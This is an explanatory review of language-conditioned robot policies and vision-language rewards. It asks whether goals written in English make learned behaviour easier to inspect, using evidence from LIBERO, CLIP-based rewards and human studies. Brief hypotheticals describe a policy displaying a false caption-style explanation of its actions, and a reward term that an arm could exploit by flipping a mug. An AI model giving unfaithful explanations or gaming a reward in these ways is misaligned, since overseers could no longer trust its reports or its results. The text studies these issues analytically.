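# Do Goals Stated in Words Make Learned Control Policies Easier to Inspect?

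## What is a language-conditioned control policy, and what is there to inspect?

A control policy is a rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. A thermostat's rule fits on one line, but a current robot's is a neural network with billions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell what the rule is by reading them. A language-conditioned control policy also takes a sentence, such as "pick up the mug", as input, so that one network can serve for many tasks. Most of the research is on robot arms, with some on cars and simulated bodies.

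Because the sentence is in ordinary English, it seems that anyone can read the policy's goal. Whether reading the sentence helps a person understand what the network has learned depends on where the system uses the words and what else shapes its behaviour.

### Observations, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot arm is at a table with a mug and a bowl on it. Many times a second, its controller receives an observation o, made up of the latest camera images and joint positions, and returns an action a, a command to the joints or the gripper. The policy π(a | o) gives the probability of each action given the observation. A language-conditioned policy, π(a | o, l), also depends on an instruction l. With the table unchanged, "pick up the mug" and "pick up the bowl" should produce different movements.

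The notation shows that the network receives the sentence as input, but the sentence may still have no effect on the network's output.

Engineers obtain policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning the arm tries things out and receives a reward, a number that scores the result: say 1 at every moment when the mug is in the gripper and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total,

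J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula mentions mugs. The reward function carries the whole task.

Imitation learning needs no reward. A person steers the arm through the task, perhaps fifty times, while the computer stores the camera images alongside the person's actions. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training then minimises the difference between the network's action and the person's action at each recorded moment. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, describes cloning as the pragmatic choice for real robots, since nobody has to design a reward and the arm does less risky exploring. But the recordings contain movements without their purposes, which makes inspection harder. If the mug was on the left side of the table in every demonstration,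 the recordings fit the goal of reaching left as well as the goal of picking up the mug.

### Three places where words can enter

*Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a survey of language-conditioned manipulation, sorts the field by how each system uses language. One reinforcement learning system may use language to shape its reward while another uses it to condition its policy. The survey treats these as fundamentally different functions, even though the learning method is the same. Three places where language enters a system matter for inspection.

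The first is the reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to kneel from the single phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn texts and images into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture and its caption land close together. The reward at each moment is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the phrase and the vector for the current image:

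R(s) = CLIP_L(l) · CLIP_I(ψ(s)) / ( ‖CLIP_L(l)‖ ‖CLIP_I(ψ(s))‖ ),

where s is the state of the simulated world, ψ(s) is the image of it, and CLIP_L and CLIP_I are the text and image networks. A score of this kind, for how well an outcome matches a sentence, is a semantic reward. Once training ends CLIP has no more work to do, and the finished policy has no input for a sentence. The phrase is then a fact about the policy's history. It may not even be the whole of that history. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score images against goals such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", but they add the score to a reward that engineers wrote by hand, so the sentence states only part of what the training optimised.

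Words can also be an input at run time, and a policy that takes them this way is language-conditioned in the strict sense. Such policies are usually trained by behavior cloning. An annotator labels a recording of a movement with a sentence such as "pick up the mug", and the network learns to reproduce the movement from the images and the sentence. The operator can later change the sentence without retraining the network.

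Finally, the policy can generate text before it acts, which is called written reasoning or embodied chain of thought. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies one such policy, DeepThinkVLA. Given the instruction "turn on the stove", DeepThinkVLA first generates a few sentences that locate the stove and its knob in the image and name the next movement. It then produces ten actions conditioned on the image, the instruction and its own text. After those ten actions, it generates new text and repeats the process.

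Any one of these can occur alone. The kneeling humanoid had words only in its reward. An ordinary cloned policy has an instruction as input, but no reward or written reasoning. NVIDIA's driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) can reason in writing without an instruction. It takes camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a passage of reasoning, and then generates a path for about the next six seconds; user commands and navigation directions are optional. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the text prompt for Alpamayo 1, a model of the same family, asks only for reasoning followed by a trajectory. The prompt therefore names no destination or manoeuvre. The example is clearest for the model just after supervised training, because NVIDIA then adds a round of reinforcement learning in which another model grades the reasoning.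 Some capable policies use no words at all. One is ACT, an 80-million-parameter policy for two-armed manipulation, which other researchers use as a language-free control for that reason.

A reader therefore learns different things from the words depending on where they are used. A sentence in the reward describes what training encouraged, while an instruction describes what the policy was asked to do. Written reasoning looks most like an explanation of the action, but whether it is one depends on how much it influenced that action.

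### From a sentence to a motor command

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together. The name comes from Google's RT-2 of 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a simple mechanism. The model received a camera image and a request such as "move coke can to Taylor Swift" (a photograph of the singer stood on the counter), and it returned a string of numbers like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". These numbers specified the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches, then sent the same request with a new picture. One task could take dozens of rounds.

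Newer designs separate the part that processes images and words from the part that generates motion. One example is π0.7, a model of about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It takes up to four camera views, each with a short history, along with the robot's joint positions and a text prompt. The backbone, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that starts from Google's Gemma 3, processes these inputs together. The rest of the system receives the backbone's activations, which are large arrays of numbers with no straightforward interpretation.

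A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, draws on those activations and produces a chunk of 50 future actions at once. It does so by flow matching, which starts from random noise and pushes the noise step by step towards a plausible movement. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which uses the same general layout at 552 billion parameters, sets out the training rule compactly. Take a demonstrated chunk A and some noise ε, and mix them in proportion τ, a number between 0 and 1:

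A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA.

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, π0.7 starts each chunk from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in five steps. Because the noise differs each time, the same picture and sentence can lead to different movements. This is useful for an object like a mug, which can be grasped by the handle or the rim.

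The robot executes the first 15 or 25 actions of the chunk and then switches to a new one. Most of the π0.7 robots run at 50 commands a second, so a chunk spans one second and the arm uses the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, explains that chunking lets one slow pass through the large backbone produce actions for many control steps.

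During training, π0.7's backbone learns separately by predicting encoded actions, and errors from the action expert do not flow back into it. This matters for inspection because the two networks learn from different signals, so the backbone may represent the sentence well even if the action expert, which shapes the motion, makes little use of that representation.

The prompt contains more than the user's request, so someone who types "peel vegetables" has written only part of the goal that the policy conditions on. A sample prompt begins "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler" and then specifies a speed, a quality score and no mistakes. A person can supply the subtask, but in autonomous operation a second model generates it, and a third can add synthetic pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

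### Three things a person might inspect

Someone inspecting such a system can examine its stated goal, its behaviour, or its internal computation. Reading the stated goal takes seconds, while examining behaviour requires running trials, ideally in scenes that differ from the training scenes. To study the internal computation, a researcher records activations while the robot works, tries to decode information from them, and alters them to see what changes.

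It would be convenient if these agreed, so that the cheapest could stand in for the others. The table shows why nobody can assume it. Suppose every demonstration had the mug on the left and the bowl on the right, and every label was "pick up the mug". At least three different policies fit that data perfectly:

- one that picks up whatever object the sentence names;
- one that picks up mugs, whatever the sentence;
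- one that moves to a fixed point on the left and closes the gripper.

All three policies have the same stated goal and behave identically on the training table. If someone swaps the mug and the bowl, the fixed-point policy grasps the bowl. If the objects stay where they are and someone asks for the bowl, only the policy that follows the sentence grasps it. Until someone makes one of these changes, the policies differ only inside the network.

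Real training data can cause the same problem. Ai and colleagues warn that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore language there and copy the familiar behaviour. Finding the instruction inside the network doesn't show how much the policy relies on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined five VLAs and could recover the instruction from the internal activity of each, but four of the five gave it less weight than vision whenever the scene alone revealed the task.

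When a sentence is used in the reward, Rocamonde and colleagues note that the reward will be wrong if the text leaves out something the person intended, or if the vision-language model generalises badly. For example, "The mug is in the gripper" leaves out the coffee in the mug. Written reasoning adds another text that can conflict with the rest. Reviewing earlier work, Trinh and colleagues observe that policies differ in whether they follow the instruction or the generated text when the two name different objects.

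### LIBERO, and what its instructions have to supply

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one simulated benchmark, LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots learn one task after another. It has 130 tabletop and household tasks. Each comes with an instruction, a starting layout, 50 demonstrations by human operators, and a goal written as a logical formula using predicates such as On(A, B) or In(A, B). The simulator ends the episode when the formula is true. Success therefore means that the objects ended up in the right arrangement, and the score doesn't show why the policy moved them there.

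Three of the suites, Goal, Spatial and Object, have ten tasks each. The remaining hundred tasks divide into 90 short ones and ten long ones, and the ten long ones form the suite known as Long. Studies of VLAs commonly use these four suites of ten. Trinh and colleagues went through the task files to establish what each suite requires of language:

| Suite | Scenes | What the ten tasks ask for | What the instruction must supply |
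|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | Ten different goals, such as turning on the stove | The goal itself |
| Spatial | 1 | Put a bowl on a plate | Which of two identical bowls |
| Object | 10 | Put one object in a basket | Which object |
| Long | 9 | Ten different goals, most with several parts | Little, because the scene fixes the task |

The last column describes what someone new to the scene would need to be told, though a trained policy may need less. Object has ten scenes for ten tasks, so a policy can learn which object goes with which layout without using the instruction. Grant and colleagues found one VLA that did almost as well on Object with an empty instruction. Long has ten tasks over nine scenes, so eight of the tasks have a scene to themselves. High scores on these two suites are therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

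The Goal suite is the informative one because the same opening image fits all ten tasks, so a policy that ignored the instruction would have to guess. Even there, a policy could succeed on the ten familiar instructions without understanding them, because with so few it can treat "turn on the stove" as an arbitrary label for one stored movement. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in their original experiments, where full task descriptions gave no better performance than bare task identifiers.

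## What has been claimed for goals stated in words, and what would make the claims true?

Researchers recommended language as a way to understand trained agents years before anyone had built a vision-language-action model (VLA). Papers that make this claim often also claim that an agent given its goals in words is easier to extend to new tasks, usually in the same paragraph of the introduction. The two claims need different evidence, and researchers have tested extensibility far more than interpretability.

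### The interpretability claim

Leike, Krueger and colleagues made an early, careful version of the claim in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a network learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions as its reward. This separates what to achieve from how to achieve it, and the hope is that someone who understands the reward model knows what the agent is trying to do. Leike and colleagues suggested giving the reward model a written instruction as an input. They wrote that natural language "might lead to substantially better interpretability", especially for abstract concepts that are hard to show in pictures of a network's features. It might also make the model generalise in ways that people find easier to predict.

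The "might" is deliberate, since the same passage cautions that a reward model's internal representations may not line up with short English phrases unless engineers train for the match. That training also has to avoid producing rationalizations, which are plausible explanations that played no part in producing the result. The paper is a research agenda and has no experiment on the point. It also describes the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward that the finished policy seems to be pursuing. Better wording can't fix this gap. Training can stall, or the agent may never try the right actions, so even someone who understands the reward perfectly still has to check the policy.

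In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) built an agent that pushes coloured objects around in a simulator using two policies. A high-level policy π_h(g | s) takes the state s and picks a sentence g. A low-level policy π_l(a | s, g) then chooses actions a for five steps to make the sentence true, and the high-level policy picks again. Jiang and colleagues called the high-level policies human-interpretable because their actions are sentences, which should make failures easier to recognise and diagnose.

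This claim has some merit. Suppose the task is to put the objects in order of colour, and the agent fails. A person can tell from the log of sentences whether the high-level policy chose the wrong arrangement or the low-level policy failed to produce the right one, but not why the high-level policy made its choices. That policy is a neural network that estimates a long-run reward for each of 80 fixed sentences (240 in a more varied version of the environment) and picks the one with the highest estimate. It would work just as well with 80 numbered buttons, provided each button sent the same sentence to the low-level policy. How it chooses is therefore as opaque as in any other neural network. Jiang and colleagues asserted interpretability and measured task performance, but did not test whether a person could find the fault by reading such a log.

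*Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni, 2020), a later paper, measured interpretability. The researchers trained an agent in a grid world on instructions like "go to the green ball before go to the green box". During training, a linear classifier (a single simple layer) predicted the agent's current target from its internal state, and the classifier's errors helped train the agent. The researchers then froze the agent, recorded its internal states and trained a new classifier on the recordings. This classifier identified the target more accurately than one trained on the states of an ordinary agent. Measuring interpretability is progress, although the experiment tested whether a classifier, rather than a person, could interpret the agent's states. The effect on the agent's skill was mixed. When the researchers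 introduced an unfamiliar type of object, success rose from 12% to 25% on one level and fell from 17% to 10% on another.

Other papers again asserted interpretability instead of testing it. *Learning Invariable Semantical Representation from Language for Extensible Policy Generalization* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) assumes that natural language is a general representation "with interpretability", and its experiments are about generalisation. More recently, *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) used the word "transparency" instead. Its model takes a long-term instruction and outputs each action with a short description of what it is doing now. It is trained to imitate an expert's actions and the captions that go with them. Agreement with those captions can be measured, but this only shows how well the model captions. A model could learn to caption the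 expert's behaviour and copy the expert's movements well without the captions influencing the movements.

### The extensibility claim

The evidence for extensibility is better. Jiang and colleagues trained one low-level policy and used it, unchanged, under three high-level policies, one each for arranging, ordering and sorting objects. The low-level policy had learned from 600 instructions, which the researchers expanded to more than 10,000 with paraphrases and synonyms. If the agent fails at one instruction during training but happens to make another sentence true, their method relabels the attempt as a successful example of that sentence.

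A second policy, trained to find out whether the structure of language mattered, received each instruction as a vector from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence and can reconstruct it. The reconstruction was perfect, so the vector held the same information as the sentence but had no separate words to recombine. When the instructions were split at random into training and test sets, the policy that received sentences carried out an average of 21.50 training instructions and 21.49 test instructions per 100-step episode.

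A harder test excluded every instruction with "red" in its first half from training. The policy that received sentences scored 20.09 on the instructions it was trained on and 8.13 on the excluded ones. The policy that received vectors dropped from 7.54 to 0.76, and random actions scored about 0.2. So the sentence policy carried over some of what it had learned about "red" from the second halves of sentences, but it still scored about 60% lower after a change that an English speaker would hardly notice. Someone who read the instructions and assumed that "red" worked the same everywhere would have overestimated the policy.

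Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, asked a different question: if a robot must work in a house it has never seen, is it better to learn a policy from language or a reward from language? They used simulated houses with 76 layouts and 14 objects, and 1,413 tasks with commands of the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". One system was a cloned policy that mapped the views and the command directly to movements. The other learned a reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. At each update their method compares what the demonstrator did with what the best policy under the current reward would do, and changes the reward to narrow the difference:

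∇L(θ) = Σ_{s,a} ( ρ_D(s, a) − ρ*_θ(s, a) ) ∇r_θ(o(s), a, l).

Here L is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, ρ_D(s, a) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and ρ*_θ(s, a) is how often the best policy under the current reward does so. The reward network r_θ takes the observation, the action and the command l as inputs. Training raises the reward for actions that the demonstrator takes more often in a given state than this policy does, and lowers it for those the demonstrator takes less often. In a new house, a planning or learning algorithm must then find a policy that earns the learned reward.

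The table gives success rates in percent.

| System | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned reward, exact planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward, trial-and-error learner | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Reward network fitted to the true reward, exact planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

A reward might transfer to new houses better than a policy does. For the command "go to the fruit bowl", the reward can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, whereas the policy needs a different route in each one. But the comparison between 36.4% and 8.5% is not quite fair to the cloned policy, because the exact planner has a complete model of the new house and the cloned policy does not. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, the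 advantage disappeared. Extra reward computed from the known layout brought DQN up to 14.9%, still far below the planner's 36.4%. I read the result as good evidence that the goal transfers but weak evidence that the ability to reach it does.

Whether goals stated in words help someone inspect a policy depends on how the policy generalizes to untested instructions. Ten objects and ten places to put them make a hundred instructions of the form "put X in Y". If "mug" has the same effect on behaviour whichever place follows it, and the other words work the same way, then ten well-chosen trials cover every object and place, and the inspector can predict the other ninety. But if the policy has learned a hundred separate responses, some good and some bad, the inspector needs a hundred trials. The words may even mislead the inspector, because an untested instruction looks just like a tested one.

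The system that Fu and colleagues built generalizes without giving the reader this shortcut. The reward carries over to a new house, but the policy there is new, so someone has to check its movements again. In the "move X to Y" tasks, the learned rewards also often wrongly gave the agent credit for reaching the destination while still holding the object, which nobody would guess from the command.

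Li and colleagues report another kind of "extensible generalization". Their agent has 24 subgoals, one for each combination of six colours and four types of object, and each subgoal has a matching phrase such as "open the red door". In the multi-room tests, the agent receives no instruction. It tries subgoals until it happens to reach the final reward, stores the successful sequence as sentences, and replays it. It succeeded 79% of the time with three rooms, 35% with five, 28% with nine, and 6% when the objects in the nine rooms also changed. A person can read the stored plan afterwards, but the sentences would not have helped anyone predict it, because the agent found it by searching. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set of subgoals rules out tasks with unfamiliar elements.

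*The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on composition for current VLAs. Xu and Wu spelled out every action, object and destination in simulated multi-step tasks, then gave the policy the commands either all in one prompt or one at a time. For π0-FAST, an earlier relative of π0.7, success rose from 8.2% to 19.5% with separate commands. For π0.5, another relative, returning the arm to its home position between commands added a further 11.8 points. Neither change gave the policies any new information about the task. Someone who had watched the robot do each step separately, and assumed it would do as well with the same commands joined by "then", would have been too optimistic.

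### Four things "interpretable" can mean

These papers use "interpretable" for several properties, and a system can have one without the others. Four are worth keeping apart:

- **Readable specification:** people give the system its goal in a form that a person can understand.
- **Predictability:** a person who knows the sentence can forecast what the policy will do in a new situation.
- **Instruction control:** changing the sentence while the scene stays fixed changes the behaviour to match.
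- **Faithfulness:** the words offered as an explanation describe what actually produced the action.

A goal can be easy to read and still fail to predict what a policy will do. For example, a policy told to "pick up the mug" might have learned only to reach left, where the mug is. If someone swaps the mug with the bowl on the right, the policy will reach for the bowl instead.

If the policy that picks up mugs whatever the sentence says were used in a café where people only ever asked for mugs, every forecast the staff made from the sentence would come true, even if they moved the mug, changed the table or added clutter. The policy would be predictable across all the situations they met, but it would lack instruction control, because it would still pick up a mug if somebody asked for the bowl.

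An arm with full instruction control can still display a false explanation of its actions. For example, an arm might always take the object named in its instruction and display "Taking the mug by the handle because the rim is wet" as it moves. That explanation is false if the text comes from a captioning component that has no influence on the grasp, and the arm reaches for the handle whether the rim is wet or dry.

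Jiang and colleagues' agent does fairly well on this list. Its subgoals are readable and drive the low-level policy, so the log accurately records what was passed from one half of the agent to the other. But no one tested predictability, meaning whether a person who knew the overall task could guess the next subgoal, or could say what the objects would look like five steps after it.

### Instruction control in bits

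Instruction control is the easiest of the four to put a number on. Place a mug and a bowl on the table, ask for each equally often, and record the instruction L and the object C that the arm chooses. The mutual information between them is

I(L; C) = H(C) − H(C | L),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the choice, in bits, for someone who doesn't know the instruction, and H(C | L) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. With two objects the maximum is 1 bit.

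Take a policy that reaches the named object 98% of the time and the other object 2% of the time. Over all the trials it chooses each object equally often, so H(C) = 1. For someone who knows the instruction, the remaining uncertainty is

H(C | L) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14,

which makes the mutual information about 0.86 bits. A second policy has learned only the mug task in this scene and always reaches for the mug. Its choice never varies, so H(C) = 0 and the mutual information is 0 bits.

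Suppose a tester asks only for the mug, the task paired with this scene in the training data. The first policy succeeds in 98% of trials, and so does the second if it fails to grasp the mug one time in fifty. More trials won't distinguish them, because the instruction never changes. If the tester asks for the bowl half the time, the first policy still scores 98%, but the second drops to 49%.

Adding scenes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the trained task in another scene is to pick up the bowl, and the tester asks for the mug in the mug scene and the bowl in the bowl scene. A policy that ignores the sentence and goes by the look of the scene will choose correctly in both. Pooled over the two scenes, its choices match the instructions perfectly, and the mutual information is one bit, all of it due to the scene. The tester should therefore report the conditional mutual information, I(L;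 C | scene), computed within each scene and then averaged. This requires at least two feasible instructions per scene, but the standard tests in LIBERO's Object suite have only one task for each layout.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a policy does what the sentence asks. A policy that always picks up the wrong one of two objects gets a full bit, because its choice depends entirely on the sentence. Instruction control requires the behaviour to match the sentence as well as depend on it, so mutual information should be reported with a success rate.

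### How well does a readable goal predict behaviour?

Predictability is harder to test, and few papers have tried. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) has one of the few quantitative results, though its goals are numbers whose meanings people chose, not sentences. The training data include pairs of images with answers to simple questions, such as which image shows the door open wider. A network learns from these pairs to describe an image by a few coordinates, such as an object's horizontal position, and the policy's goals are target values for those coordinates. After training, the researchers ran the policy with many goals and correlated each goal coordinate with the object's final position.

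With three objects on the table, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.89 for the two directions. SkewFit, a method that learns its goal coordinates without the labels, had 0.44 and 0.38. This difference is uncertain, because over five training runs the 95% intervals on the SkewFit figures were wider than plus or minus 1, and a correlation can only lie between -1 and 1. With one object, the two methods were nearly equal in one direction (0.95 and 0.94) and further apart in the other (0.94 and 0.66). With a correlation of 0.78, a straight-line prediction from the goal accounts for about 61% of the variation in where the object ends up. That is useful, but the test scored only one object's final position, not the route or what happened to the other two objects, so a policy that scattered them on the way would have scored just as well.

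No person made a forecast in that experiment. The most thorough test with people comes from a neighbouring field, where engineers write a robot's goals and constraints in formal logic. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first looked at 25 papers that claimed such specifications are interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people. So they recruited 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, and showed them boards from a game of capture the flag. Each board came with a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions with time limits, such as "at some point in the first twenty steps, the agent is at the flag". Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for the blue team, no plan could meet it, or some plans would meet it and still lose.

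Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points; random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Whether they saw a specification as a formula, a decision tree or English text made no significant difference to their accuracy, although they preferred the English. They also tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 most familiar participants were about equally confident when right and when wrong.

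The 45% figure should not carry over to robot instructions, because the English versions were logic set out line by line, with indentation, and "pick up the mug" is far simpler. But the participants' mistake could well carry over. A person who reads "pick up the mug" pictures the mug rising neatly off the table, and may not consider other movements that fit the words, such as dragging it through a row of glasses first. Siu and colleagues' participants also had an advantage that no robot operator has, because the plans in the game satisfied the specification by definition, while a learned policy may not satisfy its instructions.

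Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, came closer to a robot owner's situation. They recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the other 101 a set of 16 tasks from published evaluations of real robots. For each task, participants saw a plain request, such as moving a can of soup to the refrigerator, and a still image of the robot before it started. Depending on the trial, they also saw up to four other pieces of information: a success rate and a description of likely failures for the task itself, and the same two for a similar task. Then they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

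Each kind of information made people more likely to agree that they knew enough to assess the robot before the video and, after watching it, that they had known enough to predict the outcome. Success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures. These ratings measure how well informed people felt, not how accurately they predicted the outcome, and the results of Siu and colleagues are a reason not to confuse the two. Still, participants noticed that a request describing success and a picture left out things they wanted to know, namely how often the robot succeeds and what happens when it fails.

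People's written instructions also leave out more as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give to another person. The instructions averaged 9.1 words for single-step tasks and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps, while the share of actions, objects and destinations stated directly fell from 89% to 27%. They wrote things like "sort these by colour" and relied on the reader to work out the rest. Such a sentence seems clear because a human reader does that without effort, but the policy also has to work out what was left unsaid and may do so differently.

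In Xu and Wu's simulated tests, π0.5 succeeded 38.0% of the time when the prompt spelled out every step, and 22.8% when the prompt named the objects but gave only the intention behind each step. Someone who used even the fully detailed prompt to predict what the robot would accomplish would have been wrong in 62% of trials.

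## What does a reward written in words reveal about the policy it trains?

When a sentence is used only to compute the reward, nobody can test the finished policy by changing the sentence. The sentence describes the policy only if the reward scores match what it says and the policy learns the behavior those scores were meant to reward, rather than other behavior that also scored well.

### How a sentence becomes a score

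The kneeling humanoid's reward was the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector for the sentence and its vector for the current picture. If g and s are those two vectors scaled to length one, the cosine is their dot product, g · s. The computer calculates g once, then calculates s and the reward for each picture.

The floor, the lighting and the camera angle all affect s, so they also affect the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues propose a correction called goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second sentence to describe the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let b be the vector for that sentence, also of length one, and let L be the line through b and g. The corrected reward is

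R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α proj_L(s) + (1 − α) s − g ‖²,

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line nearest to s, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 the formula gives back the cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 g · s for vectors of length one. With α = 1 only the position along the line counts, and everything about the picture that has nothing to do with the change from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" drops out. Since the line may miss something relevant, α is a setting to tune, and most intermediate values did better than either extreme.

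The main humanoid results used plain cosine similarity as the reward, with α = 0. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per task and counted each as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits all reached 100%. Hands on hips reached 64%, and standing on one leg and crossing the arms reached 0%. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated body, which has round feet, may be unable to balance on one leg.

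The kneeling task also shows how much the result depends on things the sentence leaves out. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the policy knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The size of CLIP mattered even more. The three smaller versions all produced policies that never knelt, while the largest produced one that always did.

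Checking the reward against human judgement didn't predict that jump. Rocamonde and colleagues labelled pictures as kneeling or not kneeling and computed a distance between the labels and the reward,

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two. The distance shrank smoothly as CLIP grew, but success went from 0% to 100% in one step.

### What the score responds to

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. Their system compares the picture with the goal l and with a set of other goals l′, and computes

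p = exp(s · g_l / τ) / Σ exp(s · g_l′ / τ),

where the sum runs over the whole set, including l itself, and τ sets how sharply the goals compete. The agent receives 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The reward for "open Gmail" therefore depends on which other apps are in the set, so someone who reads only the goal has read only part of the reward. Wording mattered too. On an Android phone emulator, agents learned better from a description of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", than from the command "Open the [app] app".

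Newer systems often use similarity as a supplement. *MARVL* (2026) writes the combination as r = r_task + ρ r_vlm, where r_task is the environment's own reward and ρ sets the weight of the vision-language score. *Reward-Zero*, which Zhang and colleagues add to a hand-written reward in the same way, scores progress as

Φ(s) = 0.7 sim(image, goal) − 0.3 sim(image, first image),

so the agent gains by making the scene look more like the goal and less like the start. To test the score, they took successful recordings of five tasks, picked frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, and checked whether the score rose from each frame to the next. It rose in 13 of 18 cases, and it rose all the way through in only two of six recordings. One reason is size. In the peg-insertion task the peg is about seven pixels long in the image that CLIP receives. Zhang and colleagues describe rewards of this kind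 as interpretable, but what they measured was progress tracking and learning speed.

Some goals can't be scored from a single picture. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy world where the agent must move clockwise around a ring. No position on the ring is closer to the goal than any other, and an agent rewarded for positions failed to learn the task, but one rewarded for the change between two pictures succeeded. In the full system, a vision-language model picks which of two pictures better fits the goal, and two other networks learn rewards from those choices. The system solved all six of its control tasks in every run.

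A plain CLIP reward did worse on three of the six. When Chen and colleagues tested CLIP on 100 comparisons for opening a drawer, it was right on 7. Its score mostly favoured the wrong picture, which nobody could have guessed from the sentence describing the goal.

Tasks with several stages cause a similar problem. *Subgoals as Compass* (Choi, Jeong and Han, 2026) trains an agent to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The agent learned nothing useful from a similarity reward for the final goal, or from a weighted sum of similarities to sentences for the separate stages. The policy reached near-perfect success within a million steps after an expert's run was divided into 20 stages and two labelled pictures were supplied for each. The reward still contains sentences, but the 40 pictures seem to be why it worked, so a reader would have to inspect them too.

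Even a score that follows the goal on average may depend on how someone phrases it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, took 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their goals, and asked models to rate progress from 1 to 5. In one example, two sentences asked for a radish to go into a pink bowl, one in the form "pick, then place" and the other in the form "after picking, place". The same recording got a 1 with one of them and a 5 with the other. They counted how often a recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) from different paraphrases:

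| Model | Synonyms | Reordered sentence | Action reworded as end state, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

RoboReward-8B is a small model trained to score robot recordings. The general-purpose models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may be more consistent. But in the two model families Jeung and colleagues compared by size, larger models tended to give contradictory scores more often, so stronger models won't necessarily do better. Penalising a small model during training for giving different scores to paraphrases cut its contradiction rates from 7.6–20.0% to 4.2–5.7%.

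These contradictions undermine the main reason for calling such a reward readable. A person treats two paraphrases as the same goal, but the policy learns from the scores each one produces, which may differ.

### Rewards that a language model writes as code

A language model can also write the reward as a program. Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, are well-known examples: a person describes the task in words, and the model produces code that computes the reward. For picking up a mug, the program might contain a line like this:

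reward = −distance(gripper, mug) + 10 × height(base of mug)

A reader can check each term. The first rewards the gripper for approaching the mug, and the second rewards it for raising the mug's base. The reader may notice that turning the mug upside down also raises its base, so the arm could earn some of the reward without lifting the mug. They can then change that term and know exactly what has changed. They can also see that the line leaves out the coffee.

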